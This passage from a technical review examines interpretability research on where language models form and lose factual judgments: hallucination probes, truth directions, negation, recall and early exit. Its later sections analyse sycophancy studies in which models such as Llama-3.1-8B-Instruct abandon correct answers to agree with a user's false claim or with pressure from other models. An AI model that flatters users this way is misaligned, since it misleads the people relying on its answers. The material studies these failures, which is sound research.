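| The same, with hidden states instead of displacements | 83.6 | 76.6 | 69.9 |

How much of the gain comes from depth alone depends on the training set. When the classifier is trained on ARC-Challenge, the final token's other layers account for 3.2 of the 8.8 points gained, and the rest requires the other tokens as well. When it is trained on ARC-Easy, the final token's other layers account for 5.1 of the 5.3 points.

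Part of the gain from depth might come from a poor choice of layer for the probe. Damirchi and colleagues also trained probes on each of the top 16 layers. The best of these raised the probe's average over all nine data sets, including the one used for training, from 71.0% to 71.9% with training on ARC-Challenge, from 72.4% to 73.8% with ARC-Easy, and from 67.1% to 69.2% with OpenBookQA. On the same average, the final-token version of TaT reached 73.7% with ARC-Challenge and 77.5% with ARC-Easy, which is 1.8 and 3.7 points higher than the best single-layer probe.

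That remaining lead is an upper estimate of what depth contributes, because the classifier also changes from a linear probe to a nonlinear LSTM. A fair comparison would give a classifier of similar power the final token at a single layer. The version with all tokens at the middle layer doesn't provide this comparison, since it appears to receive only the displacement at that layer, not the full hidden state that the probe receives. Giving the LSTM the middle-layer hidden states of every token would better test how much the extra tokens help.

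### Order and differencing

To test whether the order of the steps matters, Damirchi and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a small network that processes each displacement separately and averages the results. This version was 3.6 to 6.1 points less accurate on unseen data sets, though it still beat the probe. They conclude that the way updates build on one another contains information about whether an answer is right.

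The result supports a weaker conclusion, because averaging removes both the order of the vectors and any record of which layer and token each came from. A network that can identify the vectors from layer 20 can learn a rule specific to that layer without following a path. One way to separate the effect of the path from the effect of layer identity would be to train the LSTM on the layers in a scrambled order that is the same for every text. The LSTM could still learn which layer each position corresponds to, but successive steps would no longer come from adjacent layers. If accuracy stayed the same, it would not depend on the path itself.

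The last row of the table also casts doubt on the need for displacements. With plain hidden states instead of displacements, the LSTM scored 4.3 points higher when trained on ARC-Challenge, about the same when trained on ARC-Easy, and 7.0 points lower when trained on OpenBookQA. The two versions' averages over the three training sets differ by less than a point. Damirchi and colleagues suggest that OpenBookQA is different because its prompts put a relevant fact before the question, so a classifier trained on hidden states tends to rely on the wording of that fact. This is plausible, but it is a post hoc explanation for only one of the three training sets.

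*PARALLAX* tested differencing on more models. Its DRIFT method takes hidden states from four layers in the upper part of the network and averages each over the response tokens. It then gives a linear classifier the differences between every pair of layers, plus the cosines and distances between them. A simpler version concatenates the hidden states from three of the four layers. Averaged over twelve models, DRIFT scored an AUROC of 0.669 on TruthfulQA, and the simpler version scored 0.718. On HaluBench they were almost equal, at 0.879 and 0.883.

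This is to be expected, because a linear classifier with two hidden states as input can compute their difference by assigning them opposite weights, but it can't recover the states from their difference. Differencing can therefore only remove information, which helps the classifier only if that information would have misled it.

### Other ways to encode the path

Most other designs give each layer a handful of numbers and then train a small classifier on the result. (Averaging one probe per layer and learning attention weights over layers are simpler options, which make no explicit use of the steps between layers.)

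Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, measure how closely each update follows the model's attention. For every token, they project the update onto the hidden states of the tokens in the context, which gives a share for each context token. They then compare these shares with the attention weights, using a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. A low score means the update points towards the tokens that the model attends to. They interpret a low score as a sign that attention drives the update, and a high score as a sign that the MLP dominates. That interpretation is loose, because an attention block transforms what it copies, so its output needn't point towards the hidden states it came from.

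Averaging the scores over tokens leaves one number per layer, or 32 for Llama-3-8B. With these inputs, the method scored higher than Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, which uses full hidden states, on HaluEval (0.760 vs. 0.724), SQuAD (0.763 vs. 0.711) and HotpotQA (0.798 vs. 0.770). The classifier scored higher on TriviaQA, both here (0.765 vs. 0.733) and in Qwen2.5-7B (0.823 vs. 0.768). In Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues replaced the attention weights with equal ones, which lowered the AUROC by only 0.03 to 0.06. Most of the signal therefore comes from how widely an update spreads over the context, not from its agreement with attention.

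Averaging over tokens lets uninformative tokens dilute the signal from the few that matter. In the wrong answer "The Vietnam War draft.", the probe gave "Vietnam", "War" and "draft" probabilities of being correct between 0.17 and 0.28, but gave "The" 0.98 and the full stop 0.99. The method also discards the direction of each update except in relation to the context.

Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *TriLens*, use the logit lens. At each layer they decode the attention output, the MLP output and the hidden state separately, and record only the entropy of each predicted distribution:

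H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

This gives 96 numbers for a 32-layer model. Entropy measures only how spread out a prediction is, so a layer that gives "France" 90% has the same entropy as one that gives "Egypt" 90%, if the rest of the probability is spread the same way. TriLens can therefore detect uncertainty, but it cannot directly detect a confident mistake.

The three entropies work better together than the hidden state's entropy alone, as these AUROCs for Llama-3-8B show.

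| Input and classifier | HaluEval | SQuAD 2.0 | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state entropy, linear | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.872 | 0.839 |
| All three entropies, linear | 0.873 | 0.881 | 0.925 | 0.870 |
| All three entropies, small neural network | 0.914 | 0.917 | 0.943 | 0.886 |

Yang and colleagues also tried a measure that compares layers, the divergence between each layer's prediction and the final layer's. By itself it averaged 0.844 over the four data sets, against 0.915 for the entropies. Adding it to the entropies, which are measured within each layer, changed the average by less than 0.001, so the direct comparison between layers was redundant in this set-up.

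The TriLens paper reports that TriLens beats ICR Probe by 0.12 on average, with every method run under the same conditions. But its four ICR Probe scores for Gemma-2-9B match those of Zhang and colleagues to four decimal places, which would be very unlikely if the method had been rerun on the paper's own samples. The TriLens and ICR Probe scores may therefore come from different test data, so the comparison between the entropies is more trustworthy than the comparison with ICR Probe.

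Mir (2025), in *Layer-wise Semantic Dynamics*, compares GPT-2's hidden states with an embedding of the same text from a separate sentence encoder. Mir averages the hidden states over tokens at each layer, then trains two small networks to map the averages and the embedding into a shared space. The training moves the two vectors closer together for factual texts and farther apart for false ones. A classifier using measures of the resulting path across layers reached an AUROC of 0.959.

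The alignment between the two vectors averaged 0.60 for factual texts and −0.21 for false ones. The training creates this gap, so its size is weak evidence about GPT-2's own path. The sentence encoder also receives the text, so showing that GPT-2 contributes anything would require a control without it. One of the paper's plots shows the two averages at about −0.15 and −0.20 in the middle layers, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. The more useful finding is that factual and false texts had the same mean velocity (0.263) and the same mean cosine between successive steps (0.342), even in a space trained to separate them.

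GHOST, which Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) introduce in *The Digital Dunning-Kruger Effect*, combines measures of the path with the model's output probabilities. It is meant to detect both "confused" hallucinations, in which the internal states are unstable, and "stubborn" ones, in which they settle too early. Entropy alone would miss the stubborn ones because the model is confident in them. But a model may also settle early on an easy question that it gets right, so early settling alone doesn't indicate an error. Mao and colleagues report that GHOST outperforms other methods based on internal states and uses less than a tenth of the computation of methods that rely on repeated sampling. Because GHOST combines two sources of information, its overall score doesn't show how much the path adds to the output probabilities.

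ICR Probe, TriLens and GHOST all use HaluEval as a benchmark, but high scores on it can be misleading. *PARALLAX* reached an AUROC of 0.98 on it with a similarity score computed from the answer texts, without using a model's internal states. DRIFT scored 0.96 on the answers supplied by the benchmark and 0.62 on answers the model wrote itself.

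## At what depth does a factual judgment form and settle?

A classifier trained on the whole path of hidden states can be accurate without showing where on the path a judgment forms. The depth researchers find depends on which of three events they look for.

### Three depths that need not coincide

The decodable depth is the first layer where a probe separates true statements from false ones, for example with an AUROC above 0.95. The stable-direction depth is the layer after which truth probes from all later layers point in roughly the same direction. The settling depth is the first layer from which a lens shows the model's final answer at every remaining layer.

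The decodable and stable-direction depths are defined for a set of statements, because fitting a probe requires many examples. The settling depth is defined for a single prompt and does not depend on the answer being correct, since a model can settle on a wrong one.

Comparing neighbouring layers isn't enough to find the depth at which a direction becomes stable. A direction that turns by 10° at every layer has a cosine similarity of 0.985 with the one before it, but after nine layers it can be at right angles to where it began. Poulis and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing every pair of layers.

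The settling depth can look too early when a lens has a default answer. Suppose the lens starts at "True" in layer 1 for every sentence. If the model's final answer about Paris and France is "True", the settling depth is 1, even if layer 1 contains no information about where Paris is. For the sentence about Paris and Egypt, the settling depth is the layer where the lens switches to "False". An average over the two sentences would describe neither, so it is better to report the depths for true and false sentences separately.

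### Layer 4 for simple facts, much later for sums

Poulis and colleagues ran nine sets of 1,000 to 2,000 statements, half of them true, through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. For each set and layer, they trained a probe on 70% of the statements and tested it on the rest. The table shows six of the sets. Its last column gives the share of total variation in the layer 25 hidden states that lies along the truth direction.

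| Type of statement | Example | Truth becomes decodable | Share of variance at layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City fact | The city of Paris is in France. | near-perfectly from layer 4 | 17.0% |
| Negated city fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | early to middle layers | 13.6% |
| Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | early to middle layers | 29.3% |
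| Count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. | early to middle layers | 3.3% |
| Count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these five cities are in Germany. | late layers | 1.1% |
| One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52. | late layers | 1.0% |

At layer 12, the AUROC for sums with one operation was still only about 0.65. By layer 25, a probe separated true sums from false ones well, although truth accounted for 1% of the variation in the hidden state. A signal can therefore be easy to decode even when it accounts for very little of that variation.

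Poulis and colleagues attribute the delay to the extra work of computing a result or keeping a count. The two-city count is an exception because a model can check both cities without counting. The use of a linear probe probably matters too. Suppose an early layer contains a signal of +1 for each city that matches its country and −1 for each that doesn't. For two facts joined by "and", the signals add up to 2 if both facts are true and to 0 or −2 otherwise, so a linear probe can separate true statements from false ones with a cut-off at 1. For a count over five cities, the stated number can be too high or too low, so the true statements lie between two groups of false ones and no single cut-off separates them. False sums create the same problem because they miss the right result by 1 to 10 in either direction. A linear probe can succeed on these tasks only after some layer has compared the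 stated number with the correct one.

The harder statements are also longer, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect of length. They probed only the final token, and truth might be available earlier at another position or in a nonlinear form.

### Why the early probes reverse on negated sentences

Between layers 4 and 10, the probe trained on plain city sentences scores negated ones the wrong way round. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer an explanation based on two directions. They model the hidden state of a statement as

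h ≈ μ + t·g + t·p·s

Here μ is the average hidden state for the data set, t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction, g, points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction, s, points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

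A linear probe with weights w, applied after subtracting μ, gives the score

(b + a·p)·t

where b = w·g and a = w·s. These two numbers measure how much the probe relies on each direction. The table compares a probe that relies mostly on the polarity-sensitive direction with one that relies mostly on the general direction.

| Sentence | t | p | Score with a = 3, b = 1 | Score with a = 1, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
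| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +4 | +4 |
| Paris is in Egypt. | −1 | +1 | −4 | −4 |
| Paris is not in Egypt. | +1 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +2 | −2 |

Both probes give the same scores to plain sentences, so no test on plain sentences could tell them apart. The probe with a = 3 gets both negated sentences wrong. If the scores also varied randomly with a standard deviation of 1, its AUROC on negated sentences would be 0.002, and the other probe's would be 0.998. A probe with a equal to b would score all negated sentences around zero and perform at chance on them.

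Bürger and colleagues used least squares to estimate the general direction g and the polarity-sensitive direction s from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used plain and negated statements on five of six topics and tested both directions on the remaining one. The general direction classified both kinds of statement accurately. The polarity-sensitive direction was accurate on plain statements, but its accuracy on negated ones was close to zero.

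For the city sentences, the product p·t is +1 whenever a sentence pairs Paris with France and −1 whenever it pairs Paris with Egypt, with or without "not". This is the "close association" that Marks and Tegmark suggested as an early stand-in for truth. Poulis and colleagues describe the early probes as capturing sentence polarity, but "association" is the better description, because polarity is the same in every plain sentence and a probe trained on plain sentences can't have learned it.

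To get from association to truth, the model has to reverse the association when the sentence contains "not". This requires multiplying two signals, which a linear probe can't do, so some layer of the network must do it before the probe can read truth. In sentences without "not", association and truth always agree, so decoding truth from them at layer 4 doesn't show that the model has judged them by then.

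### When the truth direction stops turning

Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance the general and polarity-sensitive directions each explain at every layer. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 0.38 and the general direction about 0.10. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction explained more, and the polarity-sensitive direction's share was falling.

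The same change accounts for a rotation that Marks and Tegmark had seen in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, plain and negated city sentences separated along opposite axes. The axes then turned until they were at right angles, as they were at layer 12, and lined up later. Under the two-direction formula, the difference between the average true and average false state is 2(g + s) for plain sentences and 2(g − s) for negated ones. The cosine of the angle between these axes has the same sign as

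|g|² − |s|²

The angle between the truth axes for plain and negated sentences is above 90° when the polarity-sensitive direction, s, is longer than the general direction, g. It is 90° when the two are equally long and below 90° when g is longer. A mean-difference probe trained on plain sentences starts to work on negated ones when the angle falls below 90°. If g and s are at right angles and their shares of the variance are proportional to their squared lengths, the angle in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is about 126° at layer 7 and about 90° at layer 12.

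Researchers disagree about how to interpret layer 12. Bürger and colleagues found the two-dimensional structure in several models, including Gemma-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, and call it universal. Poulis and colleagues argue that it reflects a transitional stage, because one direction is giving way to the other at layer 12. Their argument is supported by how Bürger and colleagues chose the layer, which was by the ratio of between-class to within-class variance. For a plain and a negated set together, the squared distances between the means add up to 8(|g|² + |s|²). This sum weights both directions equally, so the rule tends to select a layer where both are strong rather than one where the general direction dominates.

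The formula can still describe every layer if the lengths of g and s vary from layer to layer. The newer results undermine the assumption that the balance between them at one layer holds for the whole network.

Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, and the probes beat chance on the negated versions for only four of six topics. The balance between a and b may also explain this result. If a and b are nearly equal at that layer, small differences between topics determine whether a probe transfers or reverses. Repeating the test at layer 16 or later would show how much of the failure comes from the choice of layer.

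The directions for simple facts change less after the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on early layers differed in direction, while those trained on late layers were much more alike, with a sharp transition between. Probes for arithmetic and for counts over longer lists converged less. Part of that difference could be noise, since each probe had 4,096 weights and at most 1,400 training examples, and a weak signal leaves the weights poorly determined. Comparing two probes trained on different halves of the data at the same layer would show how similar the directions could be at best.

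Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, found convergence at similar depths with a different method. They had models write a completion that supported or refuted a statement, with and without relevant background text. For each statement, they subtracted the hidden state before the false completion from the one before the true completion. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the vectors with and without background text were nearly at right angles in early layers. The angle between them began to fall around layer 9 and reached its minimum near layer 15, while the two smaller models reached their minima later. After the minimum, the angle mostly stayed level, but it rose again in some cases where the background text contradicted what the model had learned.

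This is weaker evidence about truth than it appears, because the two prompts for each statement also differ in their instruction, to support or to refute, and this difference enters both vectors. The vectors could therefore converge because the model encodes the instruction the same way with and without background text.

### How a model recalls the fact

Judging the sentence about Paris properly requires some stored information about Paris. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two older models retrieve such information. They used about 1,200 prompts for each model that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", followed by "Apple". They identified three steps:

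1. **Subject enrichment.** Early MLP blocks add many facts about the subject at its last token. Decoding that hidden state with the output layer gave "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor" for "Iron Man". In later layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens were related to the subject. Removing the updates of ten early MLP blocks in GPT-2 cut this share by about 88%, while removing attention updates cut it by less than 30%.
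2. **Relation transfer.** Attention carries information from the other words, such as "is owned by", to the last token of the prompt. Blocking this path reduced the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%.
3. **Attribute extraction.** In later layers, attention at the last token picks the requested fact out of the enriched subject. Blocking attention to the subject there reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%.

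In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the output of at least one attention block, decoded by itself, had the final answer as its top token. The same was true of at least one MLP block in 31.3% of prompts. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so attention did more than pass on that state's top-ranked word. In 30.2% of the cases where an attention block produced the answer, the weights of a single attention head already linked the subject to the answer. Most of these heads were in layers 24 to 45 of 48.

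The third step in this account isn't the only route to an answer, since for nearly a third of the prompts no attention block ranked the answer first. The experiments also rely on the logit lens, which Geva and colleagues acknowledge is weak in early layers. Blocking attention over a range of layers can't stop information that has already moved between tokens. Editing experiments by Hase and colleagues also showed that finding where a model retrieves a fact doesn't reveal the best place to change it.

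*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* later showed that the depth of recall also depends on the length of the answer. Geva and colleagues had tracked only the first token, which might be "Wash" for "Washington". The later study applied a tuned lens to answers of one, two and three tokens that the models got right. In Pythia-6.9B, a one-token answer first reached the top rank at layer 15 on average, while the tokens of a three-token answer did so at about layers 27, 20 and 12. For example, once "New" is in place, "York" needs less processing. When the models answered wrongly, the first token of a longer answer took no more layers than a one-token answer, so we can't assume a single depth of recall for errors either.

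Verification differs from recall because the answer is already in the text. In "The city of Paris is in France", the model can compare "France" with information about Paris without having to produce the word. If Llama uses the same steps, enrichment alone might be enough to create an association signal by layer 4. An early MLP block could add France-related information at "Paris", and attention could then match it with the word "France". This would explain why truth can be decoded so early even though extraction in GPT-2 happens mostly in the upper half of the network. No experiment described here has tested this explanation directly.

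### Why a truth signal might emerge at all

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that tracking truth helps a language model predict text, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. After reading that the moon landing was a hoax, for example, a model has reason to expect another falsehood.

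They tested the idea on small transformers trained on sequences such as "Paris France Cairo Egypt". With probability ρ, both countries were right. Otherwise, both were drawn at random. A model that can tell whether the first pair is right can predict the second country better. With very many possible countries, the average saving is

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per prediction. That is 1 bit when half the sequences are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

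In the simplest, one-layer version, the network adds the country it has stored for Paris to the hidden state and subtracts the country in the text. The two cancel if they match; otherwise both remain and make the vector longer. Normalisation then turns this difference in length into a linear signal. Suppose every state has one coordinate equal to 1, and the remaining part has length 0 for true pairs and 2 for false ones. Dividing by the length of the whole vector leaves the fixed coordinate at 1 for true pairs but reduces it to 1/√5, or about 0.45, for false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that in this toy model no linear probe can separate true pairs from false ones without normalisation.

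They also trained a one-layer transformer on data in which 99% of the sequences were true, this time learning all its parameters. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but a linear truth signal appeared only after about 7,500. When every sequence was true, the signal never appeared in this network.

Evidence from news articles and a larger model supports parts of the explanation. Among events in news articles that annotators had labelled with certainty, pairs of false events came from the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. In Llama-3-8B, putting two false sentences rather than two true ones before a factual prompt cut the probability of the right answer to less than a quarter. Adding the truth direction to the hidden states at layer 11, where classification peaked, tended to raise that probability again.

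The training phases are less clearly separated in a full-sized model. The table shows results for Pythia-6.9B over the course of training, using a probe that classifies the preceding statements as true or false.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUROC of truth probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.667 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.759 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.799 |
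| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 |

The truth signal grew with memorisation but lagged behind it. In Pythia, the signal became decodable gradually across many layers, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation creates it. Their toy model therefore offers a reason why a network might track truth, but it doesn't predict where in the network the signal will emerge.

The toy data also contain no negations. A country is "true" if the network has stored it for that city, so truth and association are identical. The mechanism could explain the signal that Poulis and colleagues found at layer 4, but not how later layers reverse it for sentences with "not".

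### Early guesses and settled answers

The lens shows that answers change a lot before they settle. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, more than 75% of Pythia-6.9B's top predictions at the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about 33% of its final predictions. By the final layer, the model had replaced almost 80% of those early common-token predictions and nearly all the early predictions of rare tokens.

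These percentages compare each layer only with the last one. If a lens shows "France" at layer 8, "Germany" at layer 16 and "France" at the end, layer 8 counts as a match even though the answer hadn't settled. The share of matches at a layer is therefore an upper limit on the share of answers that have settled by then. Most early changes also don't involve a factual judgment. For example, the model isn't rejecting a belief about Paris when the lens's output changes from "the" to "France".

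The tuned lens might itself favour common words. To check this, the researchers trained a new lens in which "the" had only a thousandth of its usual weight. "The" was still the second most common top prediction in early layers, so a simple training bias is unlikely.

For one-token facts in Llama-3-8B, the right answer first became the top-ranked prediction at about layer 20, on average. That is much later than layer 4 and also later than layers 12 to 16, where the general truth direction catches up with the polarity-sensitive one in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This order is plausible, but the figures come from different versions of the model and different tasks. Layer 20 also marks only when the answer first ranks top, so on average it settles there or later. A separate plot of the last time the answer entered the top ranks showed a similar pattern across token types.

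When a prompt offers fixed options, the model seems to narrow its answer to those options before choosing one. On multiple-choice questions, the valid letters rose to the top ranks within roughly the first half of the network, and the later layers changed their order. To test this without a lens, the researchers copied the hidden state at the answer position from a sentiment question into an exam question. Pythia-6.9B still answered with A, B, C or D when they copied it in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it in a later one.

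In three of the four models, the switch happened at about the depth the tuned lens had indicated. In Llama-3-8B, the lens indicated too late a layer because "neutral" or a lower-case letter was among the top-ranked tokens. However, the experiment shows where the model chooses the answer format, not where it chooses between the answers.

The choice between answers can come very late. On sentiment questions, Pythia's average ranking favoured "positive" until the last layer. A lens would therefore tend to show the answer settling early for positive reviews and late for negative ones, even if the model had processed both equally at every layer.

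## When do later layers overwrite a correct judgment?

A late change of answer counts as overwriting only if an earlier layer favoured the right answer. Three events can look like overwriting: the right answer loses probability under a lens, a truth probe stops working or reverses, or information about what is true disappears from the hidden state. A lens or probe reading can change while the information stays intact, so each event needs its own test.

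### Three events and their tests

Suppose a model judges whether sentences are true, and let t be +1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones. At layer 16 the hidden state is (t, t), and the lens depends only on the second coordinate. A researcher trains two probes at this layer, with weights (2, 1) and (1, 2), and both classify every sentence correctly. The researcher then applies the same probes, without retraining them, after a later layer has changed the state.

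| Later layer adds | New state | Lens | Frozen probe (2, 1) | Frozen probe (1, 2) | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (t, t) | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| (0, −2t) | (t, −t) | reversed | correct | reversed | correct |
| (−t, −t) | (0, 0) | no signal | no signal | no signal | no signal |

In the middle row, one frozen probe still works and the other reverses, although no test at layer 16 could have distinguished them. A new probe trained on the changed states would still recover the truth. Loss of information is the hardest event to establish because, even if a new linear probe fails, the truth may still be encoded nonlinearly or at another token.

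Many studies compare two prompts at the same layer, for example a question with and without a misleading hint. A difference between the runs shows that the hint has affected that layer. But to show overwriting, a study must find that the right answer scored highest at an earlier layer of the misled run itself.

### False demonstrations and early exit

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task and then a new case to classify. In the misleading version, every example had a wrong label and the errors followed a fixed pattern, such as "Negative" for every positive review and "Positive" for every negative one. The researchers used the logit lens to measure accuracy after each layer, on 14 data sets and 11 models.

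In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, accuracy was similar with correct and false examples up to about layer 13. After that it mostly rose with correct examples and fell with false ones, a decline that Halawi and colleagues call overthinking. They then tried a simple form of early exit, removing the later layers and using the prediction from the last remaining layer. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with everything removed after layer 30 in GPT2-XL, 16 in GPT-J and 32 in GPT-NeoX.

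| Model | False examples, full model | False examples, early exit | Correct examples, full model | Correct examples, early exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J has a clear gain here. Still, exiting Llama-2-7B after layer 19 beat the full model on all 14 data sets. Early exit closes only 37% of the gap between GPT-J's scores with false and correct examples. By layer 16, that gap is already 16 points.

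Attention causes most of the accuracy loss in GPT-J's later layers. Removing only the attention heads after layer 16 raised accuracy with false examples to 47.6%, while removing only the MLP blocks raised it to 38.0%. Halawi and colleagues then used a toy task to pick five heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new case. Disabling these five, about 1% of the model's heads, narrowed the accuracy gap between false and correct examples by an average of 38.9% over the 14 data sets, with little effect on accuracy with correct examples. Disabling five random heads barely narrowed the gap.

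These results all concern how the right label scores under the lens. Halawi and colleagues argue that a right answer under the lens means more than an accurate probe, because it lies along a direction the output layer uses. They did not test whether the right label can still be decoded after a wrong label overtakes it.

The final answer may not be an error, since the examples define a task with swapped labels. When the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in one sentiment task, accuracy still fell in the later layers, but early exit no longer beat chance. This suggests that the middle layers apply the ordinary meaning of the labels and the later layers apply the mapping in the prompt.

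Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, found the same late decline in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B and used it to design a safeguard. The model stops at the first layer where its confidence in its top label passes a threshold. If no layer passes, it answers the question without the examples. They choose the threshold on a calibration set so that the expected loss relative to using no examples stays below a chosen limit. That limit applies to the average over all prompts. If helpful examples lowered the error rate by 20 points on half the prompts, false examples could raise it by 20 points on the other half without exceeding the limit.

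### Agreement with a user's false claim

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, put a false opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", before exam questions from MMLU. Seven models agreed with the opinion 63.7% of the time on average. The user's claimed expertise changed any model's rate by only 4.4 points at most.

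In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the logit lens favoured neither the right answer nor the user's during the first ten layers. The two separated at layers 16 to 19. When the user gave no opinion, the right answer pulled ahead. When the user gave one, the right answer never built up a strong lead, and the user's answer was dominant by about layer 19. Despite the paper's title, the user's opinion seems to have prevented a strong lead for the right answer rather than overwritten one, at least as far as the lens can show.

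Wang and colleagues also describe a second stage, in which the model's internal representation diverges more deeply. Their evidence is that the KL divergence between the lens predictions for the two prompts rises sharply around layer 23 and later. But this may only mean that the two predictions become more definite. Their patching experiment doesn't show when the opinion takes effect either, because they patched Llama at layer 32, its last layer, where the swapped state already contains the results of all the earlier layers.

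Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, located the effect earlier in the same model. They kept only science questions that the model answered correctly on its own but incorrectly after a user made a false claim. They copied the last token's hidden state from the run without the claim into the run with it, one layer at a time. This began to restore the correct answer at about layer 12, although the lens showed no preference until layer 17.

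The control was a prompt without any opinion, in which the letters of the right answer and one wrong answer were swapped. This also changes the model's output, for example from D to B, but only because the right answer now has a different letter. Patching from the plain run into this one had almost no effect before layer 17. Layers 12 to 16 therefore contain something specific to the user's opinion before the lens can decode any answer.

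A few early attention heads bring the opinion to the last token. Chen and colleagues selected questions on which the model gave in, so agreement started at 100%. Restoring four of the early heads to their plain-run outputs cut agreement to 13.5%. Before this selection of questions, false opinions could flip the model's answers to 32.8% of the questions it demonstrably knew. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion was spread over more heads.

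The researchers also tested whether these heads' outputs contain the wrong answer itself by copying them from one trivia question into an unrelated one. Copying the late heads' outputs made the first question's wrong answer much more likely in the second. The early heads' outputs had about a fifth of that effect, so the early heads seem mainly to mark which option the user prefers, and later heads then retrieve it. On this account, the model retrieves the wrong answer instead of first retrieving the right one and then discarding it.

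Pushback such as "Are you sure?" comes closer to overwriting, because the model has already given the right answer. Only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same as for a stated opinion. Several of the heads specific to pushback still encoded the right answer after the user's objection, and restoring their earlier outputs moved the model back towards it. Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress the right answer. Llama changed its answer on 38.6% of the questions it knew, but Gemma did so on only 0.8%, too few to repeat the analysis.

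### Pressure from other models and probes below chance

In *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026), the false claim comes from other models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct received 400 humanities questions that it had answered correctly on its own, each with arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer. In the conditions with the strongest effect, the wrong answer overtook the right one in the lens readout at layers 14 to 17.

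The researchers then copied the last token's state from runs without pressure into runs with it. Up to layer 12 this had no measurable effect, because the arguments in the prompt changed the state again in later layers. Copying at layer 14 raised the right answer's probability by 0.29, and at layer 16 by 0.67. From layer 18 on, it closed 96.8% of the gap between the two kinds of run. So the pressure mostly enters the last token's state between layers 14 and 18. Patching attention and MLP outputs separately showed that attention was responsible.

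Kumarappan and Mujoo's probe results are their most striking and the hardest to interpret. At each layer, they trained a four-way probe to predict the correct letter on runs without pressure, then froze it. On runs with pressure, the last layer's probe scored below chance (25%) in six of twelve conditions, with accuracies between 0.5% and 18.75%. They take this as evidence that pressure replaces the right answer with a wrong one, since if the signal were only lost, the probe would score at chance.

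The probe's training data contained only questions that the model answered correctly, so the correct letter was always the one the model was about to output. A probe that learned to predict the model's output would therefore perform the same on this data as one that learned to identify the correct answer. Once the model switches to a wrong answer, the probe that predicts its output must fall below chance, regardless of whether the model still represents the correct one.

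Other figures in the paper allow a rough check. Kumarappan and Mujoo use a separate classifier at layer 25 to count the questions that still lie closer to the right letter than to the wrong one. If the frozen probe tracks the letter the model is about to output, its accuracy should follow that count.

| Form of pressure | Still closer to the right letter | Frozen probe correct |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments returned by a tool | 2.0% | 0.8% |
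| Arguments presented as the model's own earlier turns | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| Arguments from unnamed sources that all agree | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| Arguments from named models | 24.3% | 18.8% |
| Unnamed arguments without a statement of agreement | 64.3% | 63.0% |
| Weak arguments from named models | 69.8% | 53.0% |
| A user's assertion alone | 56.0% | 35.5% |

The two figures are within 6 points of each other in nine of the twelve conditions and differ by 15 to 21 points in the other three. This is consistent with a probe that reads the answer letter the model is about to give. It would also be consistent with a probe that reads the model's belief, if that belief really changed. The classifier at layer 25 can't distinguish the two explanations because it was trained on the same kind of runs. The appendix describes the probes as decoding "what answer letter does this activation encode?"

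A better test would train a new probe on runs with pressure, using the correct letter as the label, and evaluate it on other questions. High accuracy would show that the right answer survives in the state. Retraining the probe worked in Jayabahu's game with an ally and a rival, where the frozen probe had predicted the opposite of the secret bit. Adding training questions that the model gets wrong without pressure would also help, because on those questions the correct letter differs from the letter the model is about to output.

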